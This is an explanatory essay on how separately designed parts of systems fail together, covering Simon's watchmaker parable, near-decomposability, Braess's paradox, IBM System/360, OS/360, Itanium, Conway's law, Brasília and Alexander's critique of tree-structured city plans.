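# When separately designed parts fail together: modular design and its limits in cities, engineering and AI

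## Dividing a complex system into parts

Modular design means building a complex thing out of parts that different people can design, improve and test independently. Cars, computers, government departments and city plans are made in roughly this way. So are many AI systems, in which developers combine separately trained models with search tools, filters and ordinary software. Modular design saves a lot of work, but the whole can fail even when every part meets its specification, because the parts affect one another. The size of this risk depends largely on how strong those effects are and whether the designers knew about them.

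A restaurant illustrates the main terms. The kitchen is a *module*, a part whose elements (cooks, stoves, fridges) depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the rest of the system. The dining room is another. Splitting the restaurant this way, with a head chef responsible for the kitchen and a manager for the dining room, is a *decomposition*. The order slip is part of the *interface*, the stated rules by which one part may affect or rely on another. An *interaction* is any effect of one part on another, whether or not an interface describes it. For example, smoke drifting from the grill into the dining room is an interaction that the interface doesn't cover. The whole restaurant is a *sociotechnical system*, one whose behaviour depends on people, organisation and technology acting together. In this case, these include the guests and staff, the shift rota, the ovens and the booking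 software.

Suppose the manager sets the booking software to fill every table at seven o'clock. More seats are filled, which is how the manager measures success, but the kitchen receives forty orders in ten minutes and the guests wait an hour. The manager has practised *separate optimisation*, improving one part by its own measure while treating the others as fixed. The long wait is an *interaction failure*, a loss that arises from how the parts affect one another. A *component test*, such as timing the cooks on a quiet afternoon, would not have revealed the problem, but a *system-level test*, such as a rehearsal dinner with all the guests arriving at once, probably would have.

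### The two watchmakers

The best-known argument for decomposition is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting their work. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, so if he puts an unfinished one down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

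Simon set the chance of an interruption at 1% for each part added, and estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. He got there by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes, which gives a factor of 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and costs Hora about five, which gives 20.
- Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million, because 0.99^1000 is roughly 0.000044, while Hora finishes nine in ten. That gives about 20,000.

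The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

The estimate is too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for a computer systems course at MIT, sets out the exact count, following an analysis by Tom Leighton. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding any one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and every try needs all the earlier parts in place. The expected number of steps for k parts is therefore S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), starting from S(0) = 0. Summing the series for n parts gives

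S(n) = (1/p)((1 − p)^−n − 1).

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this comes to 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, with n = 10, it comes to 10.57 steps per assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, which makes Hora 1,973 times as fast.

Saltzer traces the error to the middle ratio. Hora loses five parts when the phone rings, but in nine attempts out of ten it doesn't ring, and he spends ten steps finishing the piece. He averages about 9.6 steps over all his attempts, so the factor should be a little over 10 rather than Simon's 20. The error doesn't damage the argument, and Simon himself warned against taking the number seriously. The size of the pieces does matter, because dividing too finely adds work. If Hora built everything up in pairs, he would need 999 assemblies and about 2,030 steps.

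Simon concluded from the parable that complex things that evolve step by step will tend to consist of parts within parts, because those are the ones that have time to form. Saltzer points out that this is subtly different from advising a designer to start with a hierarchy, and he lists drawbacks that Simon left out. A hierarchical design may need more components or rule out a function that somebody needs, and the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

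The parable also assumes that a finished subassembly stays finished whatever Hora attaches it to, and this assumption matters most here. Another of Simon's examples illustrates it. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief working blindly would try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 trials are enough. The click is an always accurate test of a single dial, because the correct setting of dial three does not depend on the position of dial seven. If it did, the thief would learn very little from the click and would have to go back to searching combinations.

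### Strong links, weak links

Few real systems have parts as independent as those dials. Simon called the common intermediate case *near-decomposability*, where interactions are strong within parts and weak, but not absent, between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table gives his heat-flow coefficients for two of the rooms, A with three cubicles and B with two. A larger number means heat passes more easily, and a dash means no direct flow.

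| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | – | 2 | – |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | – | 100 | – | – | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | – | – | 100 |
| **B2** | – | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

The large coefficients are all in two blocks, one per room. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of what happens in the other room. The two rooms take days to reach the same temperature as each other. With these coefficients and cubicles of equal size, even the slowest-fading temperature difference within a room shrinks about twenty times as fast as the difference between the rooms. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

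Simon and the economist Albert Ando had already proved the general result. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable per subsystem. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, state the theorem precisely for a system that moves forward by one matrix multiplication per time step. Choose any tolerable error ε. Then there is a limit δ on the strength of the links between blocks, and a time T, such that whenever the links stay below δ two approximations hold:

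- Up to time T, an analyst can compute each block as though the other blocks did not exist, with an error below ε.
- At all times, including long after T, the analyst can follow the total for each block with a small matrix that has one row per block, again with an error below ε.

So the theorem justifies working on each part separately, but only over a limited period. Over longer periods, the weak links matter. The rooms' temperatures converge only because heat leaks through the walls between them, which the 1s and 2s in the table represent. If those walls insulated perfectly, the rooms would stay at different temperatures for ever. A test that stops before T would miss almost all of this slow drift.

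Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between the parts and on properties of the parts themselves. Yu and colleagues stress that the limit δ on coupling strength can depend on every entry inside every block, so applying the theorem requires full knowledge of the system. A team that knows its own part perfectly can't tell from that knowledge alone whether it can safely ignore its links to the others. The theorem also requires each element to belong to exactly one part, so it doesn't cover overlapping units such as a city's neighbourhoods.

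Where the boundaries are drawn also matters. Yu and colleagues showed this on a standard test model of a power network, made up of three copies of a smaller grid with a few extra connections between them. Replacing one of the three natural areas with a single averaged value hardly changed the simulated behaviour of the rest, but doing the same to an area with arbitrary boundaries made the simulation very inaccurate.

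Simon thought that near-decomposability was rare among conceivable systems but common among actual ones. He allowed for exceptions such as household consumption, which is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a later reprint of the paper, found the general hope "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. The objection has force because the theorem, as Ando and Simon proved it, covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. It does not guarantee that a link that looks weak in normal conditions will stay weak in abnormal ones.

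### Two teams that never settle

Strong links can defeat separate work even in a system small enough to fit on one line. Take two teams that each control one setting, x for the first and y for the second. Each team wants its own result to equal 10, and each result is the team's own setting plus c times the other team's. In every round the teams look at each other's last value and correct their own:

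x = 10 − c·y  and  y = 10 − c·x.

x and y both start at zero and follow the same rule, so they stay equal throughout, and one column per case is enough.

| Round | c = 0.1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 9.09 | −4.88 |
| 5 | 9.091 | 15.86 |
| 6 | 9.0909 | −9.03 |

With c = 0.1, the teams have nearly settled at about 9.09 after three rounds, and neither needs to know much about the other. With c = 1.2, x and y swing wider each round, even though a joint solution exists. Setting x = y gives x = 10/(1 + c), or about 4.55, where both teams have exactly what they want. They never reach it because each round multiplies their distance from it by −c, which shrinks the distance when c is below 1 and increases it when c is above 1.

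In every round, each team correctly picks the one setting that would meet its target if the other team kept its setting unchanged. But at c = 1.2, a team's result depends more on the other team's setting than on its own. Two people in bed who have each other's electric-blanket controls face much the same problem.

Adjusting more carefully doesn't solve the problem. If the teams take turns, the distance grows by 44% in each full cycle. If each moves only halfway to its preferred setting, two teams that start exactly level do settle, but any small difference between them grows by a tenth every round. Solving both equations together does work and takes a minute of school algebra, but whoever does it needs to know c. This number describes the interaction between the parts, so neither team would find it in a specification of its own part.

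### Braess's paradox

Separate choices can also settle quickly on an outcome that is worse for everyone. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in road traffic.

In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes. On the route through A, the narrow road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the wide road from A to End takes 45 minutes however many use it. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order, taking 45 minutes to B and then T/100 minutes to End. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

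Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver at Start chooses the narrow road, which takes at most 40 minutes, over the wide road, which takes 45. At A, the driver takes the shortcut and the second narrow road for the same reason. All 4,000 drivers make the same choices, so both narrow roads fill up and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85 minutes, as HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, shows. Traffic researchers call this a *user equilibrium*, a state in which no driver can save time by switching alone. It is an idealisation, since real traffic varies over time and may never reach such a state, as *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) acknowledges.

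The shortcut could have helped. If 500 drivers used it and the rest divided evenly between the old routes, the average journey would fall to about 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would arrive after 45 minutes and everyone else after 67.5, so others would soon follow them onto the shortcut. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) emphasises that the paradox arises only when travellers choose their own routes, never when a central controller assigns them. In Braess's original example, with six vehicles, the extra road raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92. The paper also describes a remedy that leaves the roads alone and changes the rules by which one driver's choice affects another's. With suitable tolls on the individual links, drivers who choose the best route for themselves also produce the best overall pattern. In the 4,000-driver version, a toll equivalent to 22.5 minutes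 on each narrow road would achieve this.

Selfish behavior isn't necessary, either. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1991 physical counterpart in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with slack safety strings beside them. Cutting the taut string can make the weight rise.

The harm depends on load, which is the biggest difficulty for anyone testing such a system. Nagurney and Nagurney report that in Braess's own example the paradox occurs only when demand lies between 2.58 and 8.89. In the version with 4,000 drivers, the same kind of calculation puts the harmful range between 3,000 and 9,000, and above 9,000 nobody would use the shortcut. A trial with 2,000 drivers would show journeys falling from 55 minutes to 40, and the city would open the shortcut expecting it to help. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*,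 caution that closing a road can likewise help at one level of demand and hurt at another. They add that, even when travel times rise linearly with traffic, detecting the paradox in a general network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Evidence that closing a road can shorten journeys on real street maps comes mainly from simulation. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) reports that closing any one of six road links in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would do so. The result for each city covers only one chosen trip at one traffic volume.

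## Computers: IBM System/360 and Intel's Itanium

The strongest case for modular design comes from System/360, the family of mainframe computers that IBM announced in April 1964. IBM's earlier machines came in separate families that could not run one another's programs. History of Information's *Origins of the IBM System/360* counts seven such families between 1952 and 1962. According to IBM, customers who bought a new system had to scrap their programs and start again. Engineers also had to design each new system "from the ground up", according to Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000).

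IBM began by setting the shared rules. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) separated the computer's *architecture*, meaning the machine as a programmer sees it, from the circuits that carry it out. All six models had the same architecture, although the fastest was about 50 times as fast as the slowest. The models differed greatly inside. The smallest moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64. A standard interface connected the processor to disks, printers and other devices. The design also let the processor, memory and devices each run at their own speed, because their technologies improve at different times.

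IBM promised that a valid program that ran on one System/360 model would run on any other that had the memory, devices and optional features the program needed. The promise did not cover programs whose logic implicitly depended on how long a step took, and the manual listed results that programmers should not rely on. Engineers could therefore make a model faster without breaking its customers' software.

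Baldwin and Clark call such shared decisions *design rules*. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, they explain that the designers of a "hidden" module must obey these rules, but their other decisions do not affect the rest of the system. A team working on a disk drive doesn't have to wait for the processor team to finish. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists this parallel work as one purpose of modularity, along with keeping complexity manageable and preparing for an uncertain future.

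Engineers can gain more from trying new designs when they can replace each module separately. Suppose a computer has four modules and engineers try one new design for each. Every new design is equally likely to improve the computer by one unit or worsen it by one unit. If the engineers can replace each module separately, they keep the good designs and discard the bad ones, for an expected gain of 4 × ½ = 2. If the four new designs only work together, they must accept or reject all four. The combined gain is 4 with probability 1/16 and 2 with probability 4/16. Otherwise there is no net improvement, and the engineers keep the old designs. The expected gain is then 4 × 1/16 + 2 × 4/16 = 0.75.

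A modular system's advantage grows with the number of modules and the number of attempts at each one. Baldwin (2023), in *Design rules*, looks back on the book she wrote with Clark. She recalls a thought experiment based on System/360 in which the modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as an integrated one. She concedes that the calculation requires an estimate of how widely each module's possible results vary, which nobody has found a practical way to get.

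Other firms began to sell devices, without IBM's permission, that plugged into System/360 at the points IBM had designed for its own equipment. By 1980, more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and about 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. Baldwin acknowledges that this is a single case and that the sequence of events doesn't prove causation.

Common rules also have drawbacks. The designers of the large models wanted long, precise numbers, but these made arithmetic slow on small models, so all the models with this kind of arithmetic had to support both lengths. According to the University of Auckland's history of the machine, compatibility left each model open to competition from more efficient designs. IBM eventually introduced some models that weren't compatible.

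### OS/360 and what a module should hide

Development of OS/360, the operating system for the same computers, went much less smoothly. IBM was spending about $10 million a year on programming when its planners estimated that the new line would need $125 million, according to History of Computer Communications. Fred Brooks, who managed the System/360 project and then OS/360, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that the software was late, took more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

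Brooks put part of the blame on communication. If n people all have to coordinate with one another, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 150 people make 11,175. The people already doing the work also have to train new recruits. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Modules are the obvious remedy. If the 150 people form 15 teams of ten, with one link between each pair of teams, there are 675 links within teams and 105 between them, for a total of 780 instead of 11,175. This works only if the single link between two teams carries everything they need to tell each other.

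In Brooks's account of OS/360, the managers limited how much main memory each programming team's module could occupy but forgot to limit how often it could fetch material from disk, although the modules shared both resources. Teams that ran short of memory moved code onto the disk. They met their own targets, but the system as a whole became extremely slow because it was constantly fetching code.

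In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a rule for dividing a system into modules. Designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the other modules. He described a module as defined by "its knowledge of a design decision that it hides from all others" (quoted in Colfer and Baldwin, 2016, *The mirroring hypothesis*).

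Parnas's example was a program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, sorts the results alphabetically and prints them. Most programmers would make each step a module, but then every module depends on how the computer stores the lines, and changing the storage format means rewriting them all. Parnas gave storage its own module, which supplies any word of any line on request, so a programmer who changes the format has to rewrite only that module.

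Brooks at first disagreed with Parnas. Every programmer on OS/360 had access to the documentation for the whole system, and Brooks thought this was right. Parnas's method assumed complete and precise interfaces, and Brooks thought it disastrous to depend on getting those perfect. Twenty years later, in an anniversary edition of his book, he wrote that Parnas had been right. His worry still has some force, though. A team's decision to move code onto the disk looked like something a module should hide, but it affected every other module. Hiding a decision is safe only if its important effects stay inside the module or appear in the interface.

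### Itanium

Intel had both problems, a shared resource and effects that spread, when it developed the Itanium microprocessor in the 1990s. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a long *Wall Street Journal* account of the project. As many as 500 engineers and programmers worked on the chip in groups, each designing one piece without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together.

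In mid-1996 the team put the modules together in a floor plan for the first time, and the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The groups spent months trying to shrink their modules, which kept growing as the engineers filled in the details. Intel's managers eventually switched to a new manufacturing process that made every wire and transistor smaller but delayed the chip by a few months.

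The next problem was timing. Signals have to pass between modules on a precise schedule, and the slowest ones limit the speed of the whole chip. Engineers sped up the slow signals with small design changes. Many of these changes disrupted the timing elsewhere, so other groups had to rework their modules too. A change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people.

The areas of the modules add up, so once the team had a floor plan, it could see how much space it needed to save. Timing was harder because fixing one signal's timing could spoil another's. System/360's rules had deliberately let processors and devices run at their own speeds, but Itanium's designers couldn't do that inside a single chip.

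One big team might not have served Intel better, since by Brooks's count 500 people make 124,750 pairs who may need to communicate. The newspaper account also follows only one project, so we can't tell from it whether a different set of modules would have worked better.

### Too many modules or too few?

Ethiraj and Levinthal built a computer simulation to compare the two mistakes. In their model, unlike at Intel, the researchers know the true interactions and can see what happens when designers guess wrongly. The main version works like this:

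1. A design is a row of 30 decisions, each set to 0 or 1. That allows about a billion designs.
2. A matrix records which decisions affect which. The true structure is five groups of six decisions, with strong interactions inside each group and a few weak links between neighbouring groups, so the system is nearly decomposable.
3. Each decision gets a random score between 0 and 1 for every combination of its own setting and the settings that affect it. A decision that depends on three others has 2⁴ = 16 possible scores. The performance of the design is the average of its 30 current scores, so a random design gets about 0.5.
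4. The designers don't know the true groups. They cut the row into equal modules, and the researchers try 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30 of them.
5. In each round, the team in charge of each module picks one of its decisions at random and checks whether switching it would raise the module's own average. If so, the team makes the switch. All the teams move at once, and none considers the effect on the others.

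The last step is *local search*. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. With the correct five modules, performance levelled off at 0.680. With a single module containing all 30 decisions, it had reached 0.663 and was still rising slowly. With 30 modules of one decision each, it fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and barely improved after the tenth round.

The cycling resembles that of the two teams with strongly linked settings in the previous section. A team can also make a change that raises its own score but lowers its neighbours' scores by more. Taking turns doesn't prevent such changes, and Ethiraj and Levinthal found similar results, though they took longer to appear, when only one module changed per round.

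A single module avoids these mistakes because its team counts the effect of every change on the whole design. But the team tries only one change per round, while five modules try five. After 1,000 rounds, the single-module design had reached 0.685, slightly above where the five-module design had settled. In this version of the simulation, the main disadvantage of too much integration was that improvement took longer.

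With local search alone, designs with three or six modules did about as well as designs with the correct five, even though the boundaries between six equal modules split every true group.

The researchers also tested *recombination*, in which a firm copies a whole module from another firm. In one version, ten firms work on the same problem, and a firm replaces its module if another firm's version of that module scores higher. When the firms used only recombination, the result reversed, and too many modules did less harm than too few. Copying a large module changes many decisions at once, some for the worse, while small modules let a firm copy good decisions more selectively. Ethiraj and Levinthal think firms rarely innovate by recombination alone.

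When firms used both methods, the design with the correct five modules did best, at 0.718. Designs with 15 or 30 modules improved only slightly, because local search kept altering the modules that firms were trying to copy. The other designs all ended between about 0.69 and 0.71. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should lean towards integration.

Their own figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. They estimate that each module too many lowers performance by 0.0075 and each module too few lowers it by 0.0059. These penalties are fairly close, and much of the difference between the extremes arises because designers can have 25 modules too many but only four too few. The result is a good reason to avoid very fine divisions, but a weaker reason for a designer torn between four modules and six to choose four.

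The simulation also leaves out the main drawback of integration, the work of communicating. The single team effortlessly and correctly judges the effect of each change on all 30 decisions, whereas Brooks's team would have needed meetings and documents. Real teams can also talk to their neighbours before making a change, which the simulated teams never do. The true interactions stay fixed throughout, the modules are all the same size, and the scores are random numbers rather than measurements of a product. Ethiraj and Levinthal got similar results with larger systems and other distributions of scores, but those checks don't address the missing work of communication. They describe their own analysis as partial and list coordination and incentives among its omissions.

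### Conway's law

Designers often inherit the divisions between modules from their organisation. In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, an idea now known as *Conway's law*. Two components rarely work together unless their designers have agreed on an interface, so teams that never talk won't build a working connection between their parts. The parts may still affect each other in ways nobody has planned for.

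Management researchers call the same pattern *mirroring*. A company may also organise its teams around the product it already makes. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring. Of the 50 that described how firms and industries were organised, 70% found strong mirroring, 22% found partial mirroring and 8% found none. The sample was not random, and software was the most common subject.

By contrast, ten of the 18 descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, found no mirroring. In some projects, short-lived groups worked closely together, and in others the core developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin think that digital tools let such groups coordinate without sharing an office or employer. The form of organisation still seems to matter. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak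 and Baldwin compared pairs of software products, one from a tightly connected organisation and one from a loosely connected one. In every pair, the loosely connected organisation had produced the more modular design.

Another 64 of the studies of firms and industries addressed whether mirroring helps. The table counts their findings, which total 70 because a few studies reported more than one.

| How the organisation matched the product | Performed well | Performed poorly |
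|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partly mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Not mirrored | 13 | 10 |

The ten poor results in the bottom row all had the same cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call *premature modularization*. The firms had divided the work before they understood how the parts affected one another. Ford, for example, tried to have its suppliers design and test whole car modules in the 1990s and early 2000s, but failed. Hyundai moved more slowly, and its effort appeared to be succeeding.

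The 13 firms that did well without mirroring mostly took one of two approaches. Some built long-term relationships with other companies so that engineers from both sides could work closely together. Others deliberately made a product more modular than the organisation that designed it. Sony did this with the Walkman, and Netscape did it with its Mozilla browser when outside programmers found the code too complex to work on.

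Teams that closely mirror the structure of the current product may also fail to notice a better design that cuts across their boundaries. Makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, missed innovations this way. In a more serious case, reliance on working relationships from an older technology led to design flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

*Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) reports that the mismatch between product and organisation grows when engineers do innovative tasks, because their imperfect understanding of the modules leads them to focus on the wrong dependencies.

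Firms in the middle row of the table often dealt with this by keeping people who understood the technology on both sides of the boundary, even though they divided the work among separate teams or suppliers. This goes against a strict reading of Parnas's rule and is closer to Brooks's original view. All 20 findings were favourable, but they probably make the approach look more successful than it is. Colfer and Baldwin point out that management researchers like to study successful firms, so other companies may have tried the same thing and failed without anyone writing about them.

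## Cities: Brasília and the neighbourhood plan

City planners have tried to divide whole towns into modules. In the mid-twentieth century, many practised *functional zoning*, which gives each kind of activity its own area. CIAM, an international association of modern architects, set out the doctrine in the *Athens Charter*, which Le Corbusier wrote up in 1941 from the results of a 1933 congress. The charter reduced city planning to four functions: housing, work, recreation and traffic. Earlier planners had used zones too. According to *The Modernist City*, Holston's anthropological study of Brasília, CIAM differed in holding that these few functions covered urban life well enough for planning and that each belonged in an exclusive sector. In effect, housing, work and recreation were the modules, and traffic was the interface between them.

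The doctrine was a response to poor living conditions in fast-growing cities. During the nineteenth century, London grew from 860,000 people to 4.2 million and Berlin from 200,000 to more than 1.6 million. Many of the newcomers lived in crowded, unsanitary tenements, and cholera struck London and Paris repeatedly in the 1840s. Starting with England's Public Health Act of 1848, a series of laws allowed officials to inspect homes, fine landlords and eventually requisition land. CIAM's architects blamed the disorder largely on private landowners, who could block even the widening of a street. They wanted to go much further than these laws and give planners the power to reorganise entire cities.

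Moving a factory away from homes keeps its smoke out of the bedrooms, but it also lengthens the journey to work and takes lunchtime customers away from the local shops. A zone boundary cuts useful interactions along with harmful ones, so planners need to know about both before they draw it.

### Brasília

In 1956, the Brazilian government decided to build a new capital almost 1,000 kilometres from the coast and set its opening for April 1960. Lúcio Costa drew the master plan, and Oscar Niemeyer was the city's other main architect. Holston calls Brasília the most complete example of CIAM's principles ever built. Two great roads cross at the centre, one lined with homes and the other with workplaces. The civic core lies to one side of the crossing, and a lake and green belt surround the city for recreation. Fast avenues, traffic circles and residential cul-de-sacs replaced ordinary streets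 and corners.

Most of the homes were apartments in *superquadras*, large residential blocks with gardens and shared facilities. The planners gave the buildings the same height and façades, and they intended to allot apartments by family size rather than rank. The plan was for senior and junior officials to live side by side and for the architecture itself to weaken Brazil's class divisions.

Holston (1989) reports in *Premises and Paradoxes*, the opening chapter of his book, that the first migrants to Brasília coined the word *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis", for the shock of living there. They missed the bustle of other Brazilian cities and complained that daily life had been reduced to going between home and work. They most often explained the empty streets by saying that Brasília "lacks street corners".

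An engineer from Fortaleza told Holston that in his old neighbourhood, he went to a corner with a combined shop, restaurant and bar whenever he wanted to meet a friend or hear the news. In Brasília, he practically had to visit the friend at home or invite him over, which many people were reluctant to do. The old corner had combined trade, traffic and socialising. Socialising on the street wasn't one of the four functions, so no sector of the plan provided for it.

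Residents altered what they could. In a few commercial areas, they turned the shops back towards the street. Many senior officials moved out of the apartment blocks into individual houses across the lake. The elite joined private clubs instead of building the shared clubs in the plan.

Yet many people liked living in Brasília. Holston reports that residents of the planned city valued its good jobs and services, low crime and lack of congestion. He surveyed several ministries and found that most senior officials stayed when their appointments ended, taking similar posts elsewhere in the government, although they had better chances than most people of finding work in another city.

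The larger failure was outside the planned city. Around 1980, almost three quarters of the Federal District's population lived in satellite cities. This was roughly 900,000 of the about 1.26 million people implied by Holston's figures for the district's area and density. The capital had reproduced the rich centre and poor periphery that its planners wanted to abolish. Even so, its periphery was better served than São Paulo's. The table compares Ceilândia, the poorest satellite city, with the poorest of São Paulo's peripheral areas in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

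| Service | Ceilândia | São Paulo, Area VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with sanitary sewage | 60% | 19% |
| Homes with a telephone | 11% | 5% |
| Homes with rubbish collection | 100% | 80% |
| Streets with public lighting | 74% | 25% |

The street plan doesn't fully explain this division between rich and poor. Brazil was already very unequal, and the plan called for more mixing than the country was used to. *Utopian Methods in Brasilia, Brazil* reports that the state had sold the apartments by the end of the 1960s, and that market rents then pushed poorer residents out within a few years. Such a sale could have had the same effect in a city with ordinary streets. But the plan probably made the effect worse, because its green belt kept the nearest satellite town at least 12 miles from the centre, so people who couldn't afford the centre lived far from it.

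Holston also blames the government's decisions about how to organise the city. Senior officials received housing, cars and servants on top of their salaries, and the servants came from the satellite cities. He suggests that order in the planned city depended considerably on keeping disorder in the periphery. If so, some of the centre's success came from optimising it separately, and surveys of the centre alone would have missed the problems elsewhere.

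Poverty can't explain why the planned city's streets felt empty, because incomes there were high and services were excellent. The layout is a likelier cause, but the city's rapid growth complicates the evidence. Brasília was full of recent arrivals, and the engineer was comparing his first year there with a neighbourhood he had known for a long time. He might have felt lonely in any new city. A fair test would compare Brasília with another new capital that had ordinary streets, but Holston mainly compares it with Rio de Janeiro and Ouro Preto, which had centuries to develop. The shops are more convincing evidence against the layout, because homesickness alone wouldn't give people a reason to turn them round.

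### Trees and semilattices

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), Christopher Alexander, an architect who had also trained as a mathematician, argued that the trouble with planned cities came from a structure they all shared. His examples included Brasília, Chandigarh in India, Greenbelt in Maryland and the 1943 plan for London. He described a city as a collection of *units*, each a set of physical things that work together.

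One of his examples is a street corner in Berkeley, California, where a drugstore has a newsrack in its entrance, close to a traffic light. People waiting for the light to change look at the headlines, and some buy a paper. The light, the pavement and the newsrack form one unit. The drugstore, its entrance and the newsrack form another, so the newsrack belongs to both. Suppose a traffic engineer moves the light 30 metres down the road. It controls the traffic as well as before and the drugstore hasn't changed, but the newsrack loses customers because people no longer wait beside it. The engineer wouldn't discover this by testing the light or inspecting the shop separately.

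Alexander used two definitions from set theory to describe such overlaps:

- A collection of sets is a *tree* if, for any two sets in it, either one contains the other or they have nothing in common.
- A collection is a *semilattice* if, whenever two of its sets overlap, the part they share also belongs to the collection.

Every tree is also a semilattice, because its sets never partly overlap and so can't break the second rule. Alexander was interested in semilattices with partly overlapping sets.

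His numerical example breaks his rule for a semilattice. It has six elements and the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5}, {2,3,4}, {3,4,5}, {1,2,3,4,5} and {3,4,5,6}. The collection isn't a tree, because {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} overlap, but it isn't a semilattice either, because their common part, {2,3}, is missing. Adding {2,3} fixes the example, provided that single elements count as members of the collection. The slip doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

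Alexander then compared how many sets the two structures allow. With 20 elements, a tree can have at most 19 sets of two or more elements, including the set of all 20. This is because a tree can be built from the smallest sets upwards, starting with 20 separate pieces. Each new set joins at least two existing pieces, which reduces the number of pieces by at least one, so going from 20 pieces to one takes at most 19 joins. Gabriel and Quillien (2019) list one such tree in full in *A Search for Beauty/A Struggle with Complexity*.

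A semilattice can include every possible set of the 20 elements. Each element is either in a given set or out of it, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets, or 1,048,555 without the empty set and the 20 single elements. The collection of all possible sets satisfies the rule because the common part of any two sets is also a possible set.

The comparison is correct, but a million is the maximum, and it includes meaningless combinations such as a newsrack, a school roof and a bench across town. A real city would use very few of these sets. The count measures how many relationships a planner rules out by insisting on a tree, not how many of them matter.

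Alexander thought planners accept such a restriction because people can't easily picture overlapping groups. Someone may group an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball into fruit and balls or into large and small objects, but he claimed that nobody can visualise both groupings at once. Gabriel and Quillien add the more practical reason that designers can improve each part of a tree separately, whereas finding a good combination of overlapping parts may be much harder.

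They go too far in saying that the parts of a tree are guaranteed to be independent. Simon's building, with its cubicles inside rooms, is also a tree, but heat still leaks between the rooms. Alexander's diagrams show which things belong together but not how strongly they affect one another. Near-decomposability depends on that strength, so a city that is not a tree could still be easy to divide if the overlaps were weak enough.

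### The neighbourhoods of Middlesbrough

Alexander took his main empirical example from Middlesbrough, an industrial town in northern England. Brown (2015) describes the survey behind it, part of a planning project led by Max Lock in the 1940s. Surveyors interviewed 1,400 families, about one household in 23, about subjects such as housing, shopping and transport. Ruth Glass and Griselda Rowntree carried out the social part of the study.

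By Alexander's account, Glass recommended dividing the town into 29 neighbourhoods, with boundaries where building types, incomes and kinds of job changed most sharply. She then checked whether people in the same neighbourhood used the same elementary schools, secondary schools, youth clubs, adult clubs, post offices, greengrocers and grocers selling sugar, and found that they didn't. In the Waterloo Road neighbourhood, the areas served by the school, the clubs and the post office all had different boundaries, which crossed one another and the edge of the neighbourhood.

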